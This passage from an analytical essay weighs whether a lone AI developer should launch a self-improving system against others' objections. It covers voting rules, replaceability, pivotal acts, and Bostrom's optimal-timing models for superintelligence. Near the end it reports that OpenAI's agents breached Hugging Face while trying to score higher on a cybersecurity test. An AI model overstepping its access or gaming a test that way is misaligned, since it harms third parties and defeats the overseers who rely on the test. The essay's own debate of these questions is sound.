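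Finally, a developer can defer in action while still disagreeing, which the paper sums up as "comply in action, defy in thought". The fifth developer could still believe that the system would do great good, say so in public, and leave it switched off. Almost any rule that takes the decision away from the most optimistic person will help. Bostrom and colleagues point out that even letting the tallest person decide would work, because height has nothing to do with optimism.

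They also suggest more realistic rules. Developers could follow existing laws and customs where these prevent people from acting alone. They could hold a majority vote among everyone able to go ahead, and abide by the result. Without a vote, each could go ahead only if a majority would probably approve. Developers could also agree to wait while they devise a procedure, as American biologists did with recombinant DNA in 1974. The table applies the model's assumptions to five developers.

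| Rule | Chance that a system worth −1 goes ahead | Chance that a system worth +1 goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Each acts on their own estimate | 58% | over 99.9% |
| Each acts only on an estimate above 1.13 (the best threshold for five) | 8% | 95% |
| The tallest decides | 16% | 84% |
| Majority vote | 3% | 97% |
| They average their estimates | 1% | 99% |

Voting does nearly as well as pooling everything the developers know, and it is much easier. But somebody has to decide who may vote. If two of three capable developers favour a project and millions of people it would affect oppose it, a vote among the three seems to poll the wrong group. Bostrom and colleagues leave open the question of who should vote. They also think it may be unfair to give a vote to someone who intends to go ahead whatever the result, because only the others are giving up any freedom.

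### When one refusal wrecks a pause

Bostrom and colleagues point out that their argument also works in reverse. If a project needs everyone's cooperation, the person who thinks worst of it can block it. They illustrate this with a Norse myth in which the goddess Hel agrees to release the dead god Baldr if everything in the world weeps. Only one giantess refuses, and Baldr stays in the underworld.

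A joint pause in AI development can fail if a single company refuses to take part, and so can the coordinated slowdown that the signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* want to make possible. Suppose that five companies could pause only if all of them took part, and that the pause would be beneficial. If each company has an independent 16 per cent chance of wrongly judging the pause to be harmful and refusing, there is a 58 per cent chance that at least one refuses and the pause fails.

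A company that stays out of such a pause is therefore deciding for all five. Before refusing to join, it should ask whether it has underrated the pause, just as the fifth developer should ask whether they have overrated the system. In both cases the principle of conformity is a reason not to build alone.

This argument does not always favour caution. In *The heckler's veto is also subject to the unilateralist's curse*, Davis (2020) stresses that a person who can veto an action alone is as prone to this error as a person who can take it alone. If a company gave every member of a ten-person safety board a veto, the board would block many systems that most of its members rightly considered safe. But a mistaken veto is usually easier to reverse than a mistaken release, and Bostrom and colleagues note that the curse is worse when an action is irreversible.

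Starting a pause without unanimous agreement is one way to reduce the power of a single refuser. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, describes a pause in which one company stops its capability research, moves the staff to alignment and product work, and resumes training if others do not pause in response. A reluctant rival cannot prevent such a pause from starting but can still cause it to end. Irving concedes that the company would have to judge whether others were responding, and that companies tend not to act on such ambiguous evidence.

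### How well AI developers fit the model

The model treats developers' errors as independent, but people who build AI read much of the same research and often share the same assumptions. If all five developers made exactly the same error, they would behave like a single developer, and a system worth −1 would go ahead only 16 per cent of the time. Real groups fall between these extremes, so the curse is weaker than the formula implies, and each refusal is less informative. If the other four developers all changed their minds after reading the same paper, the fifth should read it too and give their combined objections little more weight than one critic's.

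A commenter on the LessWrong post *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* imagines a population in which 90 per cent of people take their opinion from one guru, while the other 10 per cent follow many different gurus and agree that the first guru is wrong. The minority's agreement may be better evidence, despite its smaller numbers, because its members reached the same conclusion independently. The commenter advises people to "think unilaterally, act multilaterally", which is close to the paper's slogan, but also gives a reason for it. A group can learn from its members' opinions only if they form them separately, so pressure to think alike would make those opinions less useful as evidence.

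A group can also share a bias. People who think a self-improving system is too dangerous to build seldom acquire the means to build one. Bostrom and colleagues observe that a vote among those able to act leaves these people out and may therefore favour going ahead. This makes the four refusals more significant for the fifth developer, because they come from people who were willing to build such a system but declined to switch it on. Similarly, a warning from Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, is stronger evidence than one from a lifelong opponent of AI. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes his view that no laboratory has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer".

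Developers also act out of self-interest. Dario Amodei of Anthropic acknowledges in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that commercial incentives can fuel a race to the bottom and make the risks of AI more acute. Martin, in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, considers why the companies' competing incentives could make a slowdown unlikely. Such incentives make it more likely that someone will switch on a harmful system. If the hope of profit added 0.5 to every developer's estimate of a system's value, the chance that at least one of five would switch on a system worth −1 would rise from 58 to 84 per cent.

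But self-interest can also affect the people who ask for restraint. Four companies that would lose customers to the fifth have a commercial reason to want it to wait, so their request is weaker evidence that the system is dangerous. Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013) worried in an earlier version of *The Unilateralist's Curse* that their principle could help groups that are already powerful. Their example was a cartel of mafia bosses that would collapse if any of them left. The public is better off if each boss acts alone. A developer who suspects the other four of protecting their market should look for critics who have nothing to gain from the delay.

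Perhaps the least realistic assumption is that V is the same whoever goes ahead. Amodei believes that not building AI deprives people of its benefits or "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers". If so, a careful company's system might be worth having even if a careless company's would not be. The fifth developer could then accept everything the other four say about their own systems and still think its own worth building.

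However, nearly any developer can give this reply, because nearly all can think of themselves as the careful one. In *Contra Scott on SURA*, Vitalik Buterin (2026) criticises plans that rest on the premise that "we are the good guys" and should therefore build powerful AI first. He suggests that in an ordinary conflict both sides may have equally good grounds for thinking they are right. The curse also applies to developers' estimates of their own carefulness, because these estimates contain errors and the developer with the most flattering one is the most likely to go ahead.

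In *Won't the most reckless companies naturally be the most incompetent*, Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that the most reckless developers will be too incompetent to build anything dangerous. They cite a July 2025 headline reporting that xAI's chatbot Grok had landed a contract with the US Department of Defense while its most advanced version was still calling itself Adolf Hitler. One case cannot establish a trend, but xAI built a leading model and won a government customer despite a conspicuous failure to control its chatbot.

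### The mavericks who were right

The most awkward evidence against the principle of conformity comes from history. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going for the United States. Most others with access to the documents presumably thought leaking them would be wrong, so a vote among them would have kept the papers secret. The 2013 version of the paper also considers Galileo. On a simple reading of the principle, he should have obeyed the Catholic Church and stopped promoting the view that the Earth goes round the Sun, an implication that Bostrom and colleagues called embarrassing.

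*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* makes this its main argument. It adds Oskar Schindler, Harriet Tubman, the physician Ignaz Semmelweis and the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov to the list of people who did good by acting alone. The post argues that society already discourages such people through punishment, loss of funding and the wish to fit in. It says that a general principle of conformity would add another obstacle, and that people who want someone to stop should have to point to a specific harm.

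Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the mavericks who succeeded and forget those who failed. They also suggest that the curse may have done good in the past by offsetting excessive deference to authority, which is weaker in modern science because scientists now win prizes for originality. Another commenter on the forum post answers more simply that the model covers only people who share a goal and disagree about how to reach it. Ellsberg's colleagues were involved in what the Pentagon Papers exposed, and Schindler and Tubman were not overruling well-meaning colleagues who judged the common good differently.

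Petrov's case supports restraint. In 1983 he judged that a warning of incoming American missiles was a false alarm and did not report an attack. That took independence, but he used it to avoid setting off something irreversible.

The commenters also argued about whether new technology changes the balance. One thought that acting alone is good "until it suddenly isn't", since a modern invention might end human history, whereas somebody else would soon have invented the machine gun anyway. Another replied, correctly, that people in every age could have said the same, which is a good reason to distrust vague alarm about new inventions. But if Galileo had been wrong about the Sun, other astronomers would have had time to correct the error. Almost all the mistakes in the historical record are ones that people survived, so we can learn little from it about projects that might leave nobody to correct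 a mistake.

Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the argument in theory but thinks that existing institutions often take care of the problem. For example, a researcher who finds a molecule that might treat malaria but might also have side effects should pass it on, even though many others are screening molecules too, because later trials exist to catch the dangerous ones. Markets similarly let entrepreneurs try ideas that most people think are worthless.

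Armstrong wrote that the curse matters most for unlikely but extreme risks, poorly regulated activities and new technologies, and that future AI, though not the AI of 2016, would combine all three. A self-improving system that acts on the internet is much closer to the AI Armstrong described than anything that existed then. The forum post's defence of mavericks is persuasive for the malaria researcher, whose mistakes other people will catch, but much less so for a developer whose system would start acting in the world immediately.

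Armstrong worried more about large technology companies than small ones, because a large company can release a product to huge numbers of people at once, while governments can more easily use regulation to remove a small company's product after its release. His reasoning is reassuring about an agent like Automaton, but not about one that can move itself to new servers, because a single person could release such an agent and be unable to recall it.

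### What a lone dissenter needs

Bostrom and colleagues do not claim that a person must never act against the majority. But if the other four developers disagree, the fifth needs to explain the disagreement by more than confidence in their own judgement, since the other four are presumably confident too.

The best explanation for the fifth developer's disagreement would be evidence that the other four lack. Perhaps the fifth has run a test in which the system repeatedly failed to get out of its enclosure, and the others decided without knowing the result. We could then infer little about the test from their refusals, and the fifth should show them the result. If the details are too dangerous to share widely, the fifth could show them to a few reviewers whom the other four trust. If the fifth kept the result private and went ahead, it would be the only judge of whether the test was any good,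 and a developer who wants to proceed is poorly placed to find the test's flaws.

If the four see the evidence and change their minds, the fifth is no longer acting alone. If they still disagree after taking it into account, the evidence loses most of its value as a reason to override them. The fifth would then have to show what is wrong with their response, such as that they misread the test, all relied on one mistaken paper, or have a financial interest in the delay. The fifth should be able to persuade at least some people outside the dispute who were not already on the fifth's side.

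How much a developer must do to address others' objections before going ahead depends on what happens if the developer is wrong. A developer testing an agent that can be switched off at any time may reasonably go ahead after a short discussion and learn from the result. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks people who help to build something that might kill everyone need "a damn good reason" to continue (Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*). For a self-improving system that nobody could recall, an argument that four capable and willing developers have examined and rejected is unlikely to be good enough.

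## The view that a careful developer should build before a careless one

The arguments for restraint so far have compared the fifth developer's system with no system at all. Many people who build AI think this is the wrong comparison. They argue that if somebody is going to build such a system anyway, it should be somebody who takes the danger seriously, and that a careful developer who waits only leaves the work to a careless one.

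This view is a version of the replaceability argument, the claim that doing something risky is acceptable because someone else would do it anyway. People who make this argument usually mean that one person's refusal would change nothing. The careful developer goes further and claims that refusing would do harm, because the replacement would be worse.

### Amodei's race to the top

Anthropic is the best-known company based on this argument. Dario Amodei founded it in 2021 with six other former OpenAI researchers. *Two Anthropics* (Dubach, 2026) divides their original reasoning into two claims. The first is that powerful AI will arrive whether or not safety-minded companies are at the frontier, so they have to be there. The second is that, once there, they will raise their rivals' safety standards by competing on safety. Dubach thinks the first claim has held up well but the second is in trouble.

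Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that whether people lose control of a model depends on how carefully its developers train it, how well they can see what it is doing, and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. Amodei therefore rejects the comparison of building AI to rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster. A careful company can reduce the risk from its own models and, Amodei thinks, from other companies' models too.

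Amodei calls this wider effect the "race to the top". Other companies can copy safety techniques once Anthropic publishes them. Responsible practices also attract good researchers, so rivals have to match the practices to compete for staff. Amodei asks recruits who join because of such a practice to tell the companies they turned down, and he reports that after a few of these messages the other companies become much more interested in it. Outsiders can hardly check this account, which is a chief executive's description of his own company's influence, but companies that compete for the same few researchers would have reason to respond this way.

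Amodei stresses that this is not a plan to finish a safe system before somebody else finishes an unsafe one. In the same essay, Amodei proposes legal speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, so the essay is not a defence of the fifth developer's project. But Amodei also opposes a pause, partly to keep authoritarian states from building powerful AI first, so the argument is still partly about who builds it first.

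Amodei admits that the strategy has a drawback. A leading company can do more to raise other companies' standards, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". He adds in a footnote that a company can have some of this influence without leading. This weakens the case for being in front, since a company in third place can also publish a safety technique.

Careful developers have another reason to work at the frontier. Safety researchers may need very capable models, both to study, because findings from weak models may not carry over, and to do some of the research. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) describes this as a common argument for racing and rejects it. In the earlier *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei compares slowing down in 2023 to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria, but thinks researchers can learn so much from today's models that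 companies should now slow down and study them. The need for capable models to study is therefore a reason to have a frontier model, but a much weaker reason to rush to build the next one.

### When building first lowers the risk

Three numbers make the argument exact. Let b be the risk of catastrophe if the careful developer builds the system, o the risk if another developer builds it, and q the chance that another developer builds it if the careful one holds back.

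If the careful developer holds back, a catastrophe happens only if someone else builds the system and it goes wrong, so the risk is q × o. If the careful developer builds and its success stops everyone else, the risk is just b. Building is then safer only when

b < q × o

Suppose the careful developer's system has a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, a rival's has a 20 per cent chance, and there is an 80 per cent chance that a rival builds one. Holding back leaves a 16 per cent risk of catastrophe (80 per cent of 20 per cent), while building first reduces it to 10 per cent. The numbers are invented, but anyone who believes something like them has a serious reason to build. With these risks, building is safer whenever the chance that a rival builds is above 50 per cent.

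The calculation changes completely if rivals build regardless. The world then has to survive both systems. Let q′ be the chance that a rival builds after the careful developer has done so. If the two systems fail independently, then

total risk = 1 − (1 − b)(1 − q′ × o)

A successful system shows rivals that it can be done and helps them raise money, so q′ may well be higher than q. If q′ rises to 90 per cent, the total risk is 1 − 0.9 × 0.82, or about 26 per cent. The table gives the total risk under other assumptions about what rivals do.

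| What happens | Total risk |
|---|---|
| The careful developer holds back | 16% |
| It builds, and nobody else does | 10% |
| It builds, and rivals carry on as before | 24% |
| It builds, and rivals become likelier to build (90%) | 26% |
| It builds, and rivals carry on but halve their own risk | 17% |
| It builds, and rivals carry on but cut their own risk to a quarter | 14% |

Being careful is not enough, because even a developer whose own system had only a 1 per cent chance of disaster would raise the total risk to about 19 per cent if q′ rose to 90 per cent. The case for building first depends on whether it prevents the later systems or makes them safer.

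A race to the top is meant to make rivals safer, which in these terms means lowering o. If b is 10 per cent and rivals are as likely to build as before, their risk would have to fall from 20 per cent to about 8 before the careful developer's contribution did more good than harm. Amodei admits that leading speeds up the field, so the same strategy also raises q′, or at least brings the rivals' systems forward. Amodei believes that Anthropic's record vindicates the strategy overall. There have been signs of influence. Anthropic committed to admitting outside evaluators, and a White House accord later advocated similar steps across the industry. But nobody can observe how fast or how safely the other companies would have moved if Anthropic had never existed.

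The argument is even weaker for a lone developer. Somebody else would probably have built an agent like Automaton before long, but releasing one money-earning agent does not stop anyone from releasing another, and Wen's public code made the next one easier to build.

### Using a powerful system to stop the others

A careful developer can get the 10 per cent result only if something keeps the others from building. One proposal is to use the new system to stop them. People who work on AI safety call a single action that decisively improves humanity's prospects a "pivotal act". The standard example, given in the wiki entry *Pivotal act*, is to build microscopic self-replicating machines and use them only to melt all GPUs, the chips on which companies train AI. Dramatic progress in proving theorems would not qualify, because it is unclear how anyone could use the proofs to change the situation.

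The idea attracts people who believe that a disaster from careless AI is likely, that governments will not prevent it in time, and that one developer might get a system to do a single dangerous task safely. A safe system that only earns money does not stop careless rivals. An AI that did one job and then stopped might also be easier to make safe than one that managed the world's affairs indefinitely. To someone with these beliefs, melting the chips can seem less reckless than leaving them alone.

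Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, objects to planning a pivotal act as well as to carrying one out. *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* recounts his earlier argument that such a plan has bad consequences long before anyone can act on it. The company has to recruit people who are willing to treat the rest of the industry as an enemy, and those people may find it hard to trust one another. If rivals learn of the plan, they have reason to fear an attack and to hurry, which makes them less careful. If the company does acquire the means to carry out the plan, its staff will feel pressure to act before somebody stops them.

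States could react more violently than companies. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum discuss a possible "decisive strategic advantage", a lead so large that whoever holds it could dominate everyone else. A country that expects a rival to gain such an advantage has an incentive to go to war first. They also point out that a developer has this advantage only if it controls its own system, and that rapid self-improvement makes control harder to keep. The plan to build first therefore requires the developer to keep control at the stage when it is most likely to lose it.

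These dangers should be counted in b. If planning and carrying out the pivotal act added 7 percentage points to the careful developer's 10 per cent risk, building would carry a risk of 17 per cent, slightly more than the risk of holding back, even if the act worked perfectly.

Critch instead proposes a pivotal process, in which many people and institutions each do part of the work. This takes more coordination but less extreme risk-taking. Eliezer Yudkowsky doubts this would be enough. According to a commenter's summary under Critch's post, Yudkowsky thinks that any act that would work is outside the Overton window (the range of policies people regard as acceptable), and that Critch's example of an "AI immune system" is too.

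Yudkowsky may be right that no respectable plan would be sufficient, but it would not follow that the unrespectable one works. He also thinks that nobody using present methods could control a superintelligence, and without control a developer could not rely on the system to melt only the right things and then stop. People might still want there to be an emergency way to disable runaway AI without wanting an AI company to own it.

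### The chemist and the vacancy

Some philosophers would deny that favourable numbers are enough to justify building. In *Utilitarianism: For and Against*, Bernard Williams (1973) describes George, an unemployed chemist with poor health and small children. An older colleague can get him a job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons, which George opposes. If he refuses, the job will go to another chemist who has no such scruples and will probably pursue the research more zealously.

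A utilitarian would tell George to take the job and would think the answer obvious, but Williams thought many people would wonder whether taking it could be right at all. The utilitarian answer depends on what Williams called negative responsibility, the doctrine that people are responsible for a worse outcome if they knowingly allow it by holding back. This doctrine leaves out the idea that each of us is "specially responsible" for what we do ourselves. In Williams's other example, a captain about to have twenty captives shot offers to free nineteen if a visitor called Jim kills one. If Jim refuses and the captain tells him "you leave me with no alternative", the captain is lying. Similarly, a careless company that builds a dangerous system cannot blame the careful company that declined to build it first.

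Other philosophers give replaceability more weight. *Replaceability, career choice, and making a difference* (MacAskill, 2014) uses it as one reason for taking a lucrative job and giving the earnings to charity. The paper also considers whether harm or a loss of integrity should rule out morally controversial jobs. On this approach, people should judge a job by the difference they would make compared with whoever would otherwise have had it.

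A utilitarian could accuse George of squeamishness. Williams replied that the accusation troubles only people who already see their moral feelings as unpleasant experiences to weigh against other harms. That seems a fair defence of George, whose refusal would speed up the research somewhat. The same defence is harder to accept from a developer whose refusal really would raise everyone's chance of dying from 10 per cent to 16 per cent.

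But George keeps the zealous chemist out by taking the laboratory's only vacancy, whereas a company that trains a powerful model does not stop a rival from training one too. Williams also warned that such examples arbitrarily restrict the available choices and ignore how the person got into the situation. Both warnings apply here, since a developer can share safety research or warn regulators without building the system, and a frontier company may have helped start the race it now uses to justify building. Williams thought George's choice would not set much of a precedent because George was not a sufficiently public figure, but a frontier company is one, and other developers will study what it does.

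If building the system really would keep a worse developer out, it might be the lesser evil, but the original objections would still carry some weight. The developer should say openly that it would prefer nobody to build the system, support rules that bind both its rivals and itself, and accept a large share of the cost if people are hurt. A company that cites careless rivals as its reason to build, while lobbying against limits on all developers, is not acting as if it builds reluctantly.

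### Small shares and joint harms

In *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975), Jonathan Glover treated "if I don't do it, someone else will" as one of several arguments that a single person's act is insignificant. He thought that anyone who judges acts mainly by their consequences would find this argument very hard to dispute.

Futility Closet's *Bean Counting* (2013) retells Glover's best-known example. A hundred bandits raid a village where a hundred people are eating lunch, and each bandit takes one person's meal. A week later the bandits are hungry again but have qualms. They notice that each lunch is a hundred beans and that nobody would miss one, so each bandit takes one bean from every plate. The villagers go just as hungry as before, although each bandit can claim to have done no noticeable harm to anyone.

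Glover concluded that we should count each contribution as a fraction of the harm, not as zero. The course notes in Pomona College's *Ethical Theory Spring 2021* (2021) call this the Principle of Divisibility. Each bandit took a hundredth of each of a hundred lunches, so he is responsible for one whole lunch, as in the first raid. The same reasoning applies to a company that thinks its latest model speeds up the field too little to matter. If ten companies together bring a dangerous system forward by five years, each has contributed six months on average.

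This does not fully answer the replaceability argument. If one bandit stays at home and a stranger takes the same beans, the villagers gain nothing. Derek Parfit's work on joint harm deals with this kind of case. Two people might shoot the same victim at the same moment, when either bullet alone would have killed. Each could truthfully say that the victim would have died anyway, yet it would be absurd to conclude that neither did wrong. Parfit blamed such conclusions on a mistake in "moral mathematics". Petersson explains in *The Second Mistake in Moral Mathematics* that the mistake is to consider only an act's own effects when judging it by its consequences. An act can also be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together do harm.

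Petersson notes that Parfit relied mainly on intuitions about harms with more than one sufficient cause. In the shooting case, those intuitions are strong enough to defeat the simple excuse that the harm would have happened anyway. Likewise, two companies that release equally dangerous systems in the same month cannot each escape blame by saying the other would have caused the harm. Parfit's point has less force against a developer whose participation would improve the outcome, as when building first stops everyone else.

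In practice, the replacement is often not exact. British politicians have defended arms sales to oppressive regimes by saying that those regimes would get weapons elsewhere. Christensen's *Selling Weapons to Oppressive Regimes* disputes this and argues that the sales do harm the regimes' victims. A substitute for a frontier AI system might arrive later, cost more or work less well, and delay alone could reverse the earlier calculation. If the rival took two more years, and safety researchers used that time to cut its system's risk from 20 to 12 per cent, holding back would leave a total risk of 9.6 per cent, which is lower than the 10 per cent from building, even if building would have stopped everyone else.

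*The Limits to Moral Erosion in Markets* (2017) describes an experiment that tested the excuse that someone else would do the same thing anyway. Participants did not use this excuse when a social norm condemned the selfish act. Where no norm existed, they were more inclined to act selfishly if another participant could do so in their place. No settled norm yet condemns building a self-improving system, so developers should expect to find the excuse more appealing than it deserves to be.

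### When every developer is the careful one

Aguirre observes that each company or country in the race believes it would be the best steward of the power that AI brings. If five developers each build a system to get ahead of the others, and each system has an independent 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 41 per cent, even if all five developers are careful. Leo Gao of OpenAI told Axios, in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), that "to survive" rival developers must coordinate to slow down.

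The five also cannot all be right about one another. Suppose each puts its own risk at 10 per cent and everyone else's at 20. Then four out of five put any given developer's risk at 20 per cent. If they are right, that developer should not build, even if its success would stop all the others, because holding back carries a risk of only 16 per cent. In the example, the careful developer's case depends entirely on a margin of 6 percentage points, and a developer that thinks slightly too well of its own safety team could easily underestimate its risk by that much.

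The value of q is also less certain than people who call AI inevitable think. Aguirre argues that superintelligence is "far from inevitable", because only a handful of companies make the specialised hardware and governments could use this to enforce limits. Frontier companies do sometimes stop, at least briefly. After OpenAI's agents breached the AI company Hugging Face while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the incident had forced OpenAI to pause its own model training, according to Axios.

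A developer's own choice also affects q. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing convinces opponents that they must race too, and could make belief in a race a "self-fulfilling prophecy". If a careful developer's restraint lowered the chance that a rival builds from 80 to 45 per cent, the risk of holding back would be 9 per cent, and even in the best case building would no longer be safer. In July 2025 Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum thought that no such race was yet under way, citing low government investment, the free movement of researchers between laboratories and the number of openly published models. That evidence is now old, and Amodei wrote in September 2026 that AI had been advancing drastically faster since the summer because it was helping to build its own successors. Faster progress makes a careless rival more plausible, but a developer may still be able to influence any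 particular rival.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what a developer should do if an opponent is certain to race whatever happens. The fifth developer is far from that situation. The four known rivals have all declined to switch their systems on, so the argument works only if there is a sixth developer who can build such a system, is less careful than the fifth, and would go ahead whatever the fifth does. If the fifth has evidence that such a developer exists, it should show it to the other four, who have just as much reason to be afraid.

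## The view that the benefits are too great to wait for agreement

Even without a careless rival, the fifth developer might refuse to wait because delay could also lead to deaths. About 170,000 people die every day, or some 62 million a year. If the system led to a superintelligence that could cure diseases and reverse ageing, each year spent trying to persuade the other four would mean roughly that many preventable deaths.

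The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who co-wrote the paper on the unilateralist's curse, has since produced the most developed form of this argument in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He rejects the comparison of superintelligence to Russian roulette, because a player who puts the gun down is safe, whereas people who forgo superintelligence still face death from ageing. He compares humanity instead to a patient with severe heart disease, who may die in surgery but will certainly die without it. Yudkowsky and Soares warn that if anyone builds superintelligence, everyone dies, and Bostrom replies that one could equally say "if nobody builds it, everyone dies".

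### Forty years or 1,400

People alive today have about 40 years left on average. Bostrom supposes that a successful superintelligence would keep everyone's yearly risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, which is about 0.07 per cent. Someone who faced that risk every year could expect to live about 1,400 more years.

Let x be the probability that launching superintelligence immediately kills everyone. Launching then raises life expectancy if

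(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true whenever x is below about 97 per cent. Yudkowsky, who once gave a figure of 99.5 per cent, would still have to decline, but hardly anyone else would. The limit is much lower if medicine improves only modestly. If people could expect 60 years after a launch instead of 40, it would be 33 per cent.

The general formula also allows for how good life is. Let m₀ be the yearly risk of death without superintelligence and m₁ the risk with it, and let q₀ and q₁ be the quality of a year of life in each case. Launching is better when

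x < 1 − (q₀ × m₁) / (q₁ × m₀)

If life after a launch were 20 years longer and also twice as good, the acceptable risk would rise from 33 to 67 per cent.

### How long to wait for a safer system

These limits apply to a choice between launching now and never launching. In practice people could wait while researchers make the system safer, so Bostrom builds a second model to find the best delay. Suppose that safety work cuts the risk by a fixed fraction g each year. If the risk is p₀ today, after t years it will be p₀e^(−rt), where r = −ln(1 − g). Someone alive today can then expect this many more years of life if the launch comes at time t:

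E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t)) / m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − p₀e^(−rt)) / m₁

The first part counts the years before the launch. The second multiplies the chance of living to see the launch by the chance that it goes well and by the 1,400 years that would follow. Life expectancy is highest when

t = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, any delay lowers life expectancy.

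Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 20 per cent and falls by a tenth each year. Waiting a year lowers it by about 2 percentage points. In the model, 2.5 per cent of people die during that year, and an immediate launch would have had a four in five chance of saving them, so waiting also loses, on average, about 2 per cent of the population. The gain and the loss nearly cancel, and the best delay is only eight months. The table gives some of Bostrom's other results.

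| Yearly fall in risk | Risk today: 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | launch now | launch now | launch now | launch now |
| 1% | launch now | launch now | launch now | 14.3 years |
| 10% | launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Long delays make sense only when the risk of AI killing everyone is high and safety improves at a moderate rate. If safety improves quickly, a short delay is enough, and if it hardly improves, people die during the wait while the risk barely falls. Launching after a short delay can still be dangerous. When the risk falls by 10 per cent a year, the best time to launch is when the chance of killing everyone is still 19 per cent.

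That figure depends heavily on the death rate during the delay. The model gives everyone the same yearly risk of death, 1 in 40, because this produces the right average lifespan. But most people alive today are fairly young, and the 62 million deaths a year are about 0.8 per cent of the world's population. The model therefore makes a short delay look about three times as deadly as it would be. With a death rate of 0.8 per cent, the formula favours waiting until the risk falls to about 6 per cent, rather than 19. The death rate would rise as today's population aged, but a starting risk of 20 per cent would still justify a delay of several years.

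Bostrom also tests what happens if people care less about benefits in the distant future. Discounting future years at 3 per cent a year makes a very long life worth less today, so there is less reason to hurry. With a risk of 20 per cent that falls by a tenth each year, the best delay grows from eight months to 2.6 years. With a 50 per cent risk, it grows from 9.4 to 11.3 years. But if life after a launch would also be twice as good, the best delay at 50 per cent risk falls to 6.7 years, because impatient people do not want to put off the improvement.

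Most people would refuse a coin flip that either doubled their remaining life or ended it now. Bostrom allows for this by making each extra year worth somewhat less than the one before. That lengthens the 6.7-year delay to 8.4 years, when the risk of killing everyone is still 21 per cent.

### Hurrying first and pausing later

Bostrom expects a burst of progress in safety research once someone builds AGI (artificial general intelligence, which he does not sharply distinguish from superintelligence), followed by slower progress as the easier problems run out. His reason is that researchers can study only weaker systems until AGI exists, but can then test it directly and use it to help with their work.

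In one scenario, AGI is five years away and safety work cuts the risk by 5 per cent a year until then. After AGI arrives, the risk falls at a yearly rate of 70 per cent for about four months, 25 per cent for the next year and 5 per cent for the five years after that. If the risk starts at 20 per cent, the best pause between building AGI and fully deploying it lasts nine months. If people could also choose when AGI arrived, the best plan, which Bostrom sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", would be to build it immediately and then pause for 16 months.

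The advice to hurry does not help the fifth developer, whose system is already ready to switch on. The advice to pause might apply, but the right length of pause depends on what the developer knows. In the same scenario, a developer who knew that the starting risk was only 1 per cent should not pause. But if the developer must learn the risk from tests, the expected pause is about a year, even if the risk is 1 per cent. Bostrom adds that testing is useful only if the people in charge are willing to let the results change their decision.

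Bostrom also warns that a pause might push work to less scrupulous developers or into secret military programmes, and that a temporary ban might become permanent. But it could make sense to wait longer if medicine improved without superintelligence. Suppose AGI already exists and carries a 50 per cent risk. If a breakthrough against ageing cut the death rate to the level Bostrom expects from superintelligence, the best pause would grow from 1.3 to 6.3 years.

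### The trade that kills 97 per cent

In a footnote, Bostrom explains that the risk in these models can also stand for the expected share of humanity that a launch would kill. Suppose, then, that a launch would certainly kill 97 per cent of people and give the remaining 3 per cent 1,400 years each. An average person could expect 42 years of life, slightly more than the present 40, so the launch passes the simple test. Most people would call it mass murder. A 97 per cent chance of killing everyone seems even worse, because the survivors of the mass murder could at least have children and rebuild.

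Bostrom replied that the simple model shows when a launch would raise life expectancy, not when the risk is acceptable, and that the later models take more into account. The reply is fair, but the problem remains on a smaller scale, because a launch with a 19 per cent chance of killing everyone has the same expected death toll as one that is certain to kill 1.5 billion people. Bostrom also thought there might be reasons to treat a lottery that kills people differently from allowing technology to advance, even if the numbers were the same. That distinction may help a government that declines to stop AI research, but it is less helpful to a developer who personally switches the system on.

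### Future generations and other things people want

The models count only people alive now, which philosophers call a person-affecting approach. If later generations count too, extinction is far worse than an equal number of ordinary deaths. Bostrom himself found in 2003 that, on this broader view, even very long delays could be worthwhile if they made extinction less likely.

In the comments on the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom wrote that he would not endorse the paper's view all things considered, but that it could be part of a more plausible view and was worth studying separately. One critic was not satisfied and compared the approach to being willing to kill others to avoid dying. Bostrom answered that voters and governments usually give little weight to people who might live thousands of years from now. The critic pointed out that governments still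 plan for nuclear waste hundreds of years ahead, and that hardly any politician would be indifferent to human extinction even if everyone alive could live out their days happily. Bostrom replied that governments spend much less on such plans than on their present citizens.

Even a modest concern for humanity's survival lengthens the acceptable delay considerably. If a 20 per cent risk falls by a tenth each year, Bostrom's formula allows a delay of eight months, which leaves a risk of 19 per cent at launch. If people would also give up a tenth of their life expectancy to make extinction less likely, the formula allows almost 11 years, which reduces the risk at launch to about 6 per cent.

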